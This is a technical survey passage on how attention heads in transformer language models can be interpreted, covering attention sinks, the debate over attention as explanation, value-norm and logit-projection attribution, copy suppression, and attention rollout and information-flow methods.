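In many heads the largest weight goes to the first token of the text, whatever the text is about. Researchers described this pattern in 2019 as "null attention" in GPT-2 and as a "no-op" in BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name attention sink. It tested whether models could process long streams of text while storing only recent keys and values, and found that they performed well only if they also kept those of the first few tokens. In Llama-2-70B, averaged over 256 sentences of 16 tokens, the initial tokens had much higher match scores than the rest in most layers. These scores were measured before the softmax, so they show a preference for the initial tokens but not what share of attention those tokens received.

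To measure the share, Barbero and colleagues use a sink rate that Gu and colleagues had proposed. It is the fraction of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1} > \epsilon \right]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. These figures are shares of heads, although the paper's introduction describes the last one as almost 80% of the attention. If 78% of heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention, its average weight over all heads could be as low as 0.63. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found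 in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the rate tends to fall as the test texts get longer.

A large weight on the first token usually adds little to the head's output, because the token's value is small. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values are much smaller than those of other tokens, even though its residual stream is unusually large. Its small key can still get a large weight because the score depends on the angle between query and key as well as on their lengths, and the first token's key points close to the direction of the queries.

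One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Barbero and colleagues measured the length of the head's value vectors and found that the beginning token had the smallest and the apostrophe the largest. The head therefore has a substantial effect when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

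Models learn sinks partly because a head cannot return an empty result. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists several changes to the attention mechanism that researchers have used to reduce sinks, including gates and clipping. Barbero and colleagues add that doing nothing is useful because heads that attend to a sink mix less information between positions. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and after many layers, or in a long text, the vectors can become too similar to tell apart.

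They tested this by changing one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change altered the vectors at other positions much more when they had removed the opening token. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text cut into different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on sequences of 128 tokens and became more common as the sequences got longer, while prediction errors stayed comparable. This result and the higher sink rate in larger LLaMA models both fit the hypothesis, but neither rules out other effects of length and size.

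Attention sinks can form without a special start-of-sequence token. Models that were not always given this token during training formed a sink at whatever token came first. In a model that was always given it, removing the token cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The higher loss is weaker evidence for the benefit of sinks than it looks, because the model had never encountered text without the token.

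The causal mask helps explain why the first token takes this role. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to the first token, and that the first token's own vector never receives information from another token. That vector is therefore always much the same.

Most recent explanations of attention sinks start with massive activations, a handful of residual stream coordinates with values thousands of times the typical size. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early feed-forward layers produce them at certain tokens. Normalisation then makes the vectors at these tokens nearly identical, so their keys hardly vary from prompt to prompt. Sinks appear in the heads whose queries align better with this nearly constant key than with the keys of ordinary tokens. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026)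 reports supporting evidence from Llama-2-7B, where the length of the first token's vector and the attention that token receives jump at the same layer.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. Massive activations may not be necessary for sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing how gradients flow through the values during training suppressed massive activations but not the sinks.

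Some attention sinks affect the output, so not all of them can be discarded as noise. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions, and calls only such sinks computationally active. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that process both images and text, in which the sink carries structured, global information that shapes the response.

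A common correction drops the first token (the sink) and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, which changes what they measure. Suppose one head gives 0.90 to the sink and 0.06 to a source token, while another gives nothing to the sink and 0.20 to the same source. After rescaling, the first head's weight on the source is 0.60 and the second's is still 0.20. The first head has the stronger preference for the source among ordinary tokens, but if the transformed values are equally large, the second moves more than three times as much from the source.

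### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before transformers became dominant, researchers often highlighted the words with the highest attention weights to explain a classifier's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on sentiment and topic classification, prediction from medical records, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In their main model, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction.

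Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights showed which words mattered, ranking words by weight should agree with ranking them by other measures of importance. They used two: the gradient, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to a word when the attention weights are held fixed, and the change in the prediction after removing the word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement with the gradient averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on hockey and baseball. With an encoder that processed each word separately, agreement was about 0.65 on both.

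"Attention is not Explanation" also tests the expectation that different weights produce different predictions. One test shuffled the weights of each text 100 times. The other searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In both tests, the prediction often stayed nearly the same. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but the search found weights concentrated on "was" that gave the same prediction. The clearest exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the prediction and shifting attention away from them changed it.

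Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected attention weights to zero in topic and review classifiers, rescaled the rest, and ran the final layer again. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect how much an item matters to the output. But in most texts, removing the top item did not change the predicted class, even in models that attended over ten or fewer sentences.

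They then removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed, starting with either the highest attention weights or the largest gradients. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the number of texts in which the gradient order changed the class sooner was at least 1.6 times the number in which the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Both papers suggest that the results differ because an encoder spreads information from each word into the vectors of others, so the weight on a position no longer reflects a single word.

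Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without training a model that would produce them. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and a binary classifier reduces the weighted sum to a single number, so different sets of weights can easily give the same answer. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

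Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. Giving every word the same weight barely affected classification of news articles and newsgroup posts, so they dropped those tasks. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary from that change alone. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.

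Next, they trained a second model to copy the first model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. It did so, but the differences were less extreme than those found by the search on separate texts. To test whether the second model's weights were as informative as the originals, they gave both sets to a simple network that processes each word on its own. The table shows that network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

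| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original weights were much more useful than the deliberately different ones. They evidently contain information about which words matter for the task, even though the original model could have made the same predictions without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a decision depends on what the explanation is for. Attention can give a plausible account of a decision, but the success of their second model is a reason not to treat that account as the only faithful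 one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried the same training method on question answering and sentence inference and failed to produce different weights, so how freely attention can vary seems to depend on the task.

These results don't transfer directly to current language models. The 2019 classifiers had one attention layer just before the output, and all the information from the text passed through its weighted sum. A decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, has many heads in many layers, and its residual stream carries information past each of them. The older attention layers also used the same vector for matching and as content, so they had no separate value vector that could be close to zero, as it is at a sink. Changing the attention weights in the old models affected only the final layer, whereas in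 a decoder it changes the queries, keys and values in every later layer, and other heads may compensate.

Serrano and Smith worked with five to ten classes and warned that checking whether the model's decision changes is too coarse a test for language modelling, where almost any disturbance might change the top word. They also didn't test models with several heads per layer. However, the problem of mixed information still applies to source positions in a decoder's upper layers.

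Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They regard attention patterns as a partial signal that is useful for suggesting hypotheses about what a model does, but hold that only an intervention, such as removing heads, can establish which patterns drive its behaviour.

### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya applied such an intervention to decoders. Their hypothesis concerned function tokens, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation. These tokens are frequent in ordinary English, and might work as a chain of relays that keeps earlier information available. If so, more attention to them should help the model use its context. The researchers added a constant $\delta$ to the match score of every function token, in every head and layer:

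$$a'_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left( \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_j \right), \qquad B_j = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } j \text{ is a function token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper checks that attention moved before it looks at behaviour. With $\delta = 2$, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The paper reports these changes as increases of 16% and 24%, but those percentages are relative to very small starting weights, and the average weight rose by less than 0.3 percentage points in both models.

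Prediction did not improve consistently. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant benefit at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at some short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 at some longer ones, with a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B worsened by up to 5 points, but Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds and call the result preliminary.

Inserting commas at clause boundaries, by contrast, damaged predictions less than inserting random words at random places. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma gives the model another position where it can gather information, whereas the bias only increases reading from existing positions. But the comparison changed both the kind of token and its location, so the difference may come partly from where the commas were inserted.

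Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention declines faster with distance are worse at retrieval. Each prompt stated four facts about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 10 tokens, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B both succeeded about 36% of the time. At 80 tokens, OPT reached 84% and LLaMA 58.5%. Attention declines more slowly in OPT, so its growing advantage is what a link would predict, although Dangal and Shakya present it as evidence against one. Their better evidence is that both models became more accurate with distance while their average attention fell, but this is hard to interpret because moving the target further away also changed the spacing between the facts.

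The experiment with the bias is therefore the stronger part of the study, but its result is narrow. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90, where a sink might have absorbed the change. They also raised attention to all function tokens in all heads, whether or not a head was retrieving anything from them. A small, uniform increase in attention can fail to help even if the model depends heavily on what a few heads read from a few tokens.

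## What a head writes to the current position

Through one head, a source position contributes its attention weight times its transformed value, $c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$. This vector can have thousands of coordinates, so researchers usually reduce it to one number, either its length or its projection onto a chosen direction.

### The length of a contribution

Because an attention weight is never negative, the length of a contribution is simply the weight times the length of the transformed value:

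$$\lVert c_{ij} \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert W_O W_V x_j \rVert$$

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed this measure and called the method norm-based analysis. In the earlier example with three source positions, the third receives 0.24 of the attention, but its contribution has length 0. If the second position's transformed value were (0, 20) instead of (0, 1), its contribution would be (0, 1.8). That is nearly as long as the first position's contribution of (2.00, 0), although the second position's weight is only 0.09 and the first's is 0.67.

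Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights with the lengths of the transformed values in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the length typically varied by about 22% around its mean. For most tokens, length was almost uncorrelated with attention weight (a rank correlation of −0.06). But for the token that separates two passages, the correlation was −0.69, so its transformed value tended to be shorter where its weight was larger. Commas, full stops and the opening token showed the same pattern more weakly. All of these tokens received large weights but contributed little, as attention sinks do in GPT-style models.

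Rarer words also had longer transformed values, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly through their values. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out punctuation and special tokens, the two correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. In a German-to-English translation model, they matched source words to their translations more accurately using lengths than using weights.

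However, a contribution's length does not indicate its direction. Contributions of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both have length 2, but together they leave the current position unchanged. Length also does not indicate which concept the head moved.

### Projection onto a direction

To measure how much a source position adds to a particular concept, researchers project its contribution onto that concept's direction $d$:

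$$c_{ij} \cdot d = a_{ij}\, (W_O W_V x_j) \cdot d$$

The result is positive if the contribution strengthens the concept at the current position and negative if it weakens it. When $d$ is the direction of a candidate next token, the method is called direct logit attribution. The model has one unembedding vector per token in its vocabulary, and it computes each logit as the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream, after a last normalisation. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write the direction for token $t$ as

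$$d_t = \frac{w}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot (u_t - \bar{u})$$

Here $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector and $\bar{u}$ is the average over the vocabulary. The fraction accounts for the normalisation, where $x$ is the final residual stream, $w$ a learned scale for each coordinate and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Subtracting $\bar{u}$ removes any effect that is the same for all tokens, which would not change the probabilities. Apart from constants, the projections of the embedding and all the components' outputs add up to the token's logit minus the average logit.

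In the modified example, suppose token A has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and token B has (0.6, −0.8).

| Source position | Attention weight | Contribution | Length | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | (2.00, 0) | 2.00 | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| 2 | 0.09 | (0, 1.80) | 1.80 | +1.44 | −1.44 |
| 3 | 0.24 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole head | 1.00 | (2.00, 1.80) | 2.69 | +2.64 | −0.24 |

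Position 1 has the longest contribution, but position 2 contributes more to A and outweighs position 1 for B. The effects add up to the effect of the whole head, but the lengths do not. Ranking positions by attention weight is guaranteed to match ranking them by effect only if all positions have the same transformed value and that value points towards the token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives a similar condition for its own score, which uses this projection to find heads that retrieve answers.

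Direction also makes a large difference in real heads. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Alice", the name that occurs once. On ten such prompts, Chen and colleagues examined the heads that copy the right name to the output. The transformed value at the name had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the head's output, so the two pointed in almost the same direction. For the transformed value at the opening token, the similarity was 0.08.

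### Copy suppression

A head can attend strongly to a token and lower that token's logit. Researchers had found heads in GPT-2 Small that consistently worked against the right answer on narrow tasks. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what one of these heads, head 7 in the second-to-last layer, does on ordinary web text:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
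2. The head's query reflects this prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The contribution from that position lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues tested the last two steps using the model's weights. They first calculated what the head would write if it attended to only one token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then built a query from each token's unembedding vector and compared it with the keys of all tokens. In 95.72% of cases, the best match was the token's own key.

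Both calculations use simplified vectors that represent one token each. On real text, in 78.24% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains, the researchers kept only the part of each contribution that lowered the source token's own logit, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with averages. This changed the model's output probabilities 76.9% less than replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The 76.9% is a share of the head's effect on the output, not how often it suppresses a copy. The 5% filter is fairly permissive. In a stricter test that restricted the query to information about predicted tokens, the mechanism explained less of the head's effect.

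McDougall and colleagues found that removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident overall. They suggested that such heads might form to reduce overconfidence or to correct simple copying by earlier layers, but did not settle the question. They also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models.

Later work has found related behaviour in other models. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, identified a copy-suppressing unit in Pythia-160M. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a suppressing head in small models trained to sort lists. This head attends to the same tokens as a copying head and works in parallel with it, so, unlike the GPT-2 head, it cannot be responding to what the copying head wrote.

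*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked copying and suppression through training in three Pythia models. The prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Early in training, the models came to prefer the repeated name. In the official 160-million-parameter model, accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% by step 2,000 of 143,000, even as its general predictions improved.

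Dahiya and Blondin traced part of this error to heads that copied the repeated name. To check that these heads carried the name itself, they replaced only the values the heads read at its first mention with values from a prompt that had a different name there. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name.

At this early stage, the head that would later do most to lower the repeated name's logit gave that name less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on the logit. Both the attention and the effect increased as accuracy recovered. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the head's final parameters into the early models, the correct name's lead over the repeated one rose by 35–68% of its total improvement over training. Copying appeared before suppression, as expected if suppression develops to correct simple copying, but the timing alone does not establish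 this.

The suppressed token is sometimes the right answer. On the same kind of prompt, the GPT-2 Small head lowers the logit of the right name because other heads have already promoted it. The reduction is too small to change the model's top prediction. The head's attention weight on the name would look like strong retrieval, but its projection would be negative.

### Where projection misleads

Direct logit attribution treats every contribution as if it reached the output unchanged, but later layers may remove it first. Elhage and colleagues suggested that models might do this to free space in the residual stream. In the four-layer transformer gelu-4l, for example, one head in the first layer writes a vector that persists through the second layer. Six heads in the third layer then write nearly the opposite, cancelling about 90% of it. When researchers subtracted the first-layer head's output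 from the values that the six heads read, most of this cancellation disappeared.

Direct logit attribution nevertheless gives the first head sizeable effects on some answers. The researchers chose prompts that would show this, including "I went to university at Michigan", which the model continues with "State". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text left the attributed effects almost unchanged, so they could not have come from anything the head retrieved from the prompt. The later heads cancel the first head's vector, so the method attributes effects of the opposite sign to them. The total is correct, but either part alone would wrongly suggest that the heads were promoting or opposing an answer.

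A contribution can also matter without directly affecting the logit. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) notes that a head with little direct importance may be critical because it shapes the queries or keys of a later head. The previous-token head in an induction circuit and the pointer to "the first drink" in the lookback experiments both affect the answer by influencing where a later head attends.

### Tracing the match score as well as the value

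Some newer attribution methods include these indirect effects by following a logit back through the match scores as well as the values. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does this by differentiating the softmax. Let $p_j = (W_O W_V x_j) \cdot d$ be the projection of a transformed value before weighting, and let $S = \sum_k a_{ik} p_k$ be the head's total effect along $d$. If $s_{ij}$ is the match score, then

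$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(p_j - S)$$

Raising a position's match score therefore increases the total only if that position's projection is above the current weighted average, $S$. For token A in the example, $S$ is 2.64 and the derivatives for positions 1, 2 and 3 are −0.56, +1.20 and −0.65. Position 1 contributes +1.20 to A's logit, but attending to it slightly more would lower the logit because position 2 would lose weight. Position 3 contributes nothing, yet its derivative is larger in magnitude than position 1's, because attending to it more takes weight from the other two positions.

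The method then passes these sensitivities to the query and key, and then to the components that produced those vectors. Franco and colleagues use the same softmax derivative to divide a single attention weight among earlier components.

Chen and colleagues' UNPACK procedure needs one run of the model and no gradients or interventions. It starts with each component's credit, defined as the component's projection onto the target token's direction. UNPACK divides a head's credit among source positions according to their projections. It then splits the credit at each position into three equal parts, one each for the earlier components that built the query, the key and the value. It repeats these steps, with a similar rule for feed-forward layers, until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

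UNPACK would assign zero to position 3 in the example, because that position's projection is zero. UNPACK divides up the output the model produced, whereas the derivative estimates how that output would respond to a small change in a match score. The zero from UNPACK and the −0.65 from the derivative can therefore both be correct.

Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK's results with three connections between groups of heads that earlier interventions had established in GPT-2 Small on the Alice-and-Bob task. In one connection, a group of heads changes the queries of the heads that copy the right name. For each connection, UNPACK found the expected group in at least 95% of its traces, with a median rank of 3 or better among attention heads above the first layer.

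But components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it involved the task. Chen and colleagues compared the original prompts with versions that used three different names, so no name was repeated. With the changed prompts, established components in the third to seventh layers appeared 30–70 percentage points less often in the traces, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. They therefore distinguish credit from causal effect. If a component's credit stays high after the task is removed from the prompt, that credit is poor evidence that the component helps solve the task.

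### Functions spread over several heads

The contributions described so far each come from a single head. But a model may also spread one function over several heads and use each head for several functions, which is called attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in an 18-layer transformer in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes that Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a replacement for an attention layer. The replacement had 100,000 features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several original heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret.

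Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that features spread across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same combined error. They describe all of this as developing work. The results show that features spanning several heads and layers describe the model more compactly, which is indirect evidence that the model itself works that way.

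He et al. used low-rank sparse attention to look for the individual functions. They replaced each attention layer of Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads, with a trained layer of about 6,000 small units. Each unit writes along a single direction, and only 64 are active at any token. One unit retrieves "you" when an earlier phrase is repeated, which is a narrow form of induction. Two of the original heads account for this unit's behavior almost equally.

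For each unit, He and colleagues counted the fewest original heads needed to account for more than 90% of it. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. The main text says only about 25% are spread over several heads, which conflicts with this breakdown in the appendix. The proportions also depend on the method. Each unit can write in only one direction, so training splits any broader function into several units. Groups of units also share query and key matrices, so the method does not fully separate the different searches.

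The same method split one case of retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B into simple parts. Given "36+62=", three units carried information about the first number to the final position. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions, so the units together identify the number.

Heads that work together may also perform best when their attention is less sharp than it could be. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes heads whose average attention to the correct token levelled off at around 0.8. Sharpening one head's attention while the others remained active often made the model perform worse. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence of superposition, but even so, the result makes it hard to interpret 0.8 as a retrieval that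 is 80% complete.

Measuring the strength of one head can therefore miss most of a function that is spread across several. Suppose five heads each give a source token a weight of 0.10 and add 0.4 along a concept's direction. None would rank highly by attention, but together they add 2.0, twice as much as a single head with a weight of 0.90 and a projection of 1.0. Researchers can sum projections across heads in the same layer, but to measure the combined length they have to add the contributions as vectors first. Adding the attention weights would still ignore the value vectors.

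When one head serves several functions, its attention weight on a token may reflect a function other than the one being studied. He et al. warn that individual attention patterns can mislead for this reason. Projecting the head's output onto a concept's direction separates what the head wrote about that concept from the rest, but does not show which function led it to attend to the token.

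## Retrieval that passes through intermediate tokens

Above the first layer, the vector at a source position already contains information that heads brought in from earlier tokens. In "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", a middle-layer head that attends to the comma may retrieve the fact that John dislikes parties, even if its weights on "hates" and "parties" are zero. Induction heads rely on information that an earlier head has moved in this way, and in factual recall, lower layers add information about the subject to its last token before heads read from it. A large weight on a comma can therefore mean that the head retrieved information from a whole clause, and a word that the current position never attends to can still affect the answer.

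### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input tokens. Both treat the model as a graph with a node for each position at each layer and attention weights on the connections. The heads' weights in layer $l$ are averaged into one matrix $W^{(l)}$. Since each position also keeps its own residual stream, half of every step goes to the position itself:

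$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path from the current position down to an input token, then adds up the paths. This is the same as multiplying the matrices of successive layers:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)} \tilde{A}^{(l-1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(1)} = A^{(1)}$$

Attention flow instead treats the attention weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and finds the largest flow that could pass between the current position and one input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest connection allows, and paths that share a connection split its capacity.

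Suppose a model has two layers and three positions. In layer 1, position 2 gives all its attention to position 1, and position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 gives all its attention to position 2. Position 3 never attends to position 1, but information can still reach it through position 2. Rollout gives half the weight in each layer to attention and half to the residual connection, so it assigns position 1 a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for position 3.

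| Input token | Position 3's attention in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The rollout values are shares and sum to 1. Attention flow considers each input token separately, so its values need not.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. At the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage of rollout and flow nearly disappeared in a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention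 Visualization* (2020) also objected that neither method had been tested on a benchmark with relevance judgements from outside the model.

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it would still give position 1 a credit of 0.25 even if the layer-2 head's value and output matrices mapped everything from position 1 to zero. Its scores are never negative, so a head that suppresses a token gets the same credit as one that promotes it, and two contributions that cancel each other both count in full. Rollout also omits the feed-forward layers, which can transform or erase what a head wrote. By convention, it gives the residual stream a half share regardless of how long the vectors are.

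Attention sinks make this worse. Suppose every later position gives the first token an average weight of 0.8 in each of ten layers. After the halving, each layer moves 40% of the remaining credit to the first token, where it stays because that token can attend only to itself. Rollout then assigns the first token at least $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%, of the total, although its values may contribute almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema tested a model without a causal mask and warned that both measures would favour early tokens in a decoder unless researchers corrected for this.

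### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, replaced attention weights with the vectors that heads actually add. Their graph has nodes for the residual stream at each position, both after the attention part of a layer and after the whole layer. Connections represent contributions from individual heads, feed-forward outputs, and the residual stream carried up from below. If the vector at a node is the sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ depends on how much closer to $y$ it comes than a zero vector would:

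$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Dividing each proximity by their total gives shares that sum to 1. In the earlier example with one head and three source positions, the residual stream was (1, 1), and the contributions were (2.00, 0), (0, 0.09) and (0, 0). These four vectors sum to (3.00, 1.09). The shares are 0.49 for the residual stream and 0.49, 0.02 and 0 for positions 1, 2 and 3.

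To find the routes, the method starts from the top of the residual stream at the current position and keeps every incoming connection whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03. It repeats this at each node it reaches until it arrives at the embeddings.

On prompts where GPT-2 Small must name the person who receives a drink, the routes contained most of the heads that earlier patching experiments had identified, as well as general heads that appeared on nearly every prompt. The general heads largely disappeared when Ferrando and Voita compared the routes with those for prompts that had three different names. The method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

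In another task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The earlier patching study used a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast. With this contrast, the importance of the heads hardly changed, but with 00, the heads known for the task became less important. Ferrando and Voita take this as a sign that patching is fragile. However, a contrast ending in 01 still requires the model to compare years, so patching with the two contrasts arguably measures different things.

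Proximity still handles negative contributions poorly. In the example, a contribution of (−1, 0) would reduce the first coordinate but have a proximity of 0, however much it mattered for the answer. A large contribution can also rank high even if no later component uses it, so the routes can help identify candidates for an intervention but cannot replace the intervention.

Later methods keep the graph but weight it differently. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026) applies almost the same proximity measure to models that generate symbolic music. It first sums what all the heads in a layer carry from one source position, so opposite contributions from two heads cancel before scoring.

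*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) addresses attention paths that stop before the answer. Much attention goes to formatting marks or to hypotheses that the model later discards. The paper's method, FlowTracer, reweights the connections of an attention graph so that each position's outgoing shares count only the influence that reaches the answer. For example, a path through a comma gets credit only if it continues to the answer. The method is used to decide which tokens to reward during training, and its graph still comes from attention.

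An intermediate token may also be one the model generated. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores the influence of all preceding tokens on each generated token, then passes that influence back through the earlier generated tokens. A number in the prompt can get credit for the final answer because it affected an intermediate result. For systems that answer from retrieved documents, *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) builds a graph with a node for every position at every layer.

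Ferrando and Voita treat attention weights as constants, as does *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features through an image generator. *DifFRACT* acknowledges that its graph cannot show why the model attends where it does. Explaining that requires splitting the match scores, as Kamath and colleagues did.

### Summaries at punctuation, names and labels

If intermediate tokens store information, changing their vectors should change the answer even when the original words stay the same. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested this for positive and negative sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 Small short reviews ending "Conclusion: This movie is". Some heads read the review's adjective and verb and wrote the sentiment to the final "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Later heads at the end of the prompt read from the adjective,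 the verb and "movie".

"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" reports that Pythia-2.8b relied more on information summarized at intermediate tokens when it completed short stories about two people who love or hate parties. The model must predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous about an invitation. Heads that retrieved the person's preference attended mainly to the comma after a phrase such as "John hates parties". The sentiment also appeared at the repeated name near the end of the story, where later heads read it.

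The researchers replaced the value vectors at commas in one story with those from a story with the opposite preference. They froze the attention weights so that attention could not shift away from the altered commas.

| Values replaced | Change in the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Phrase without the comma | −38% |
| Commas alone | −37% |

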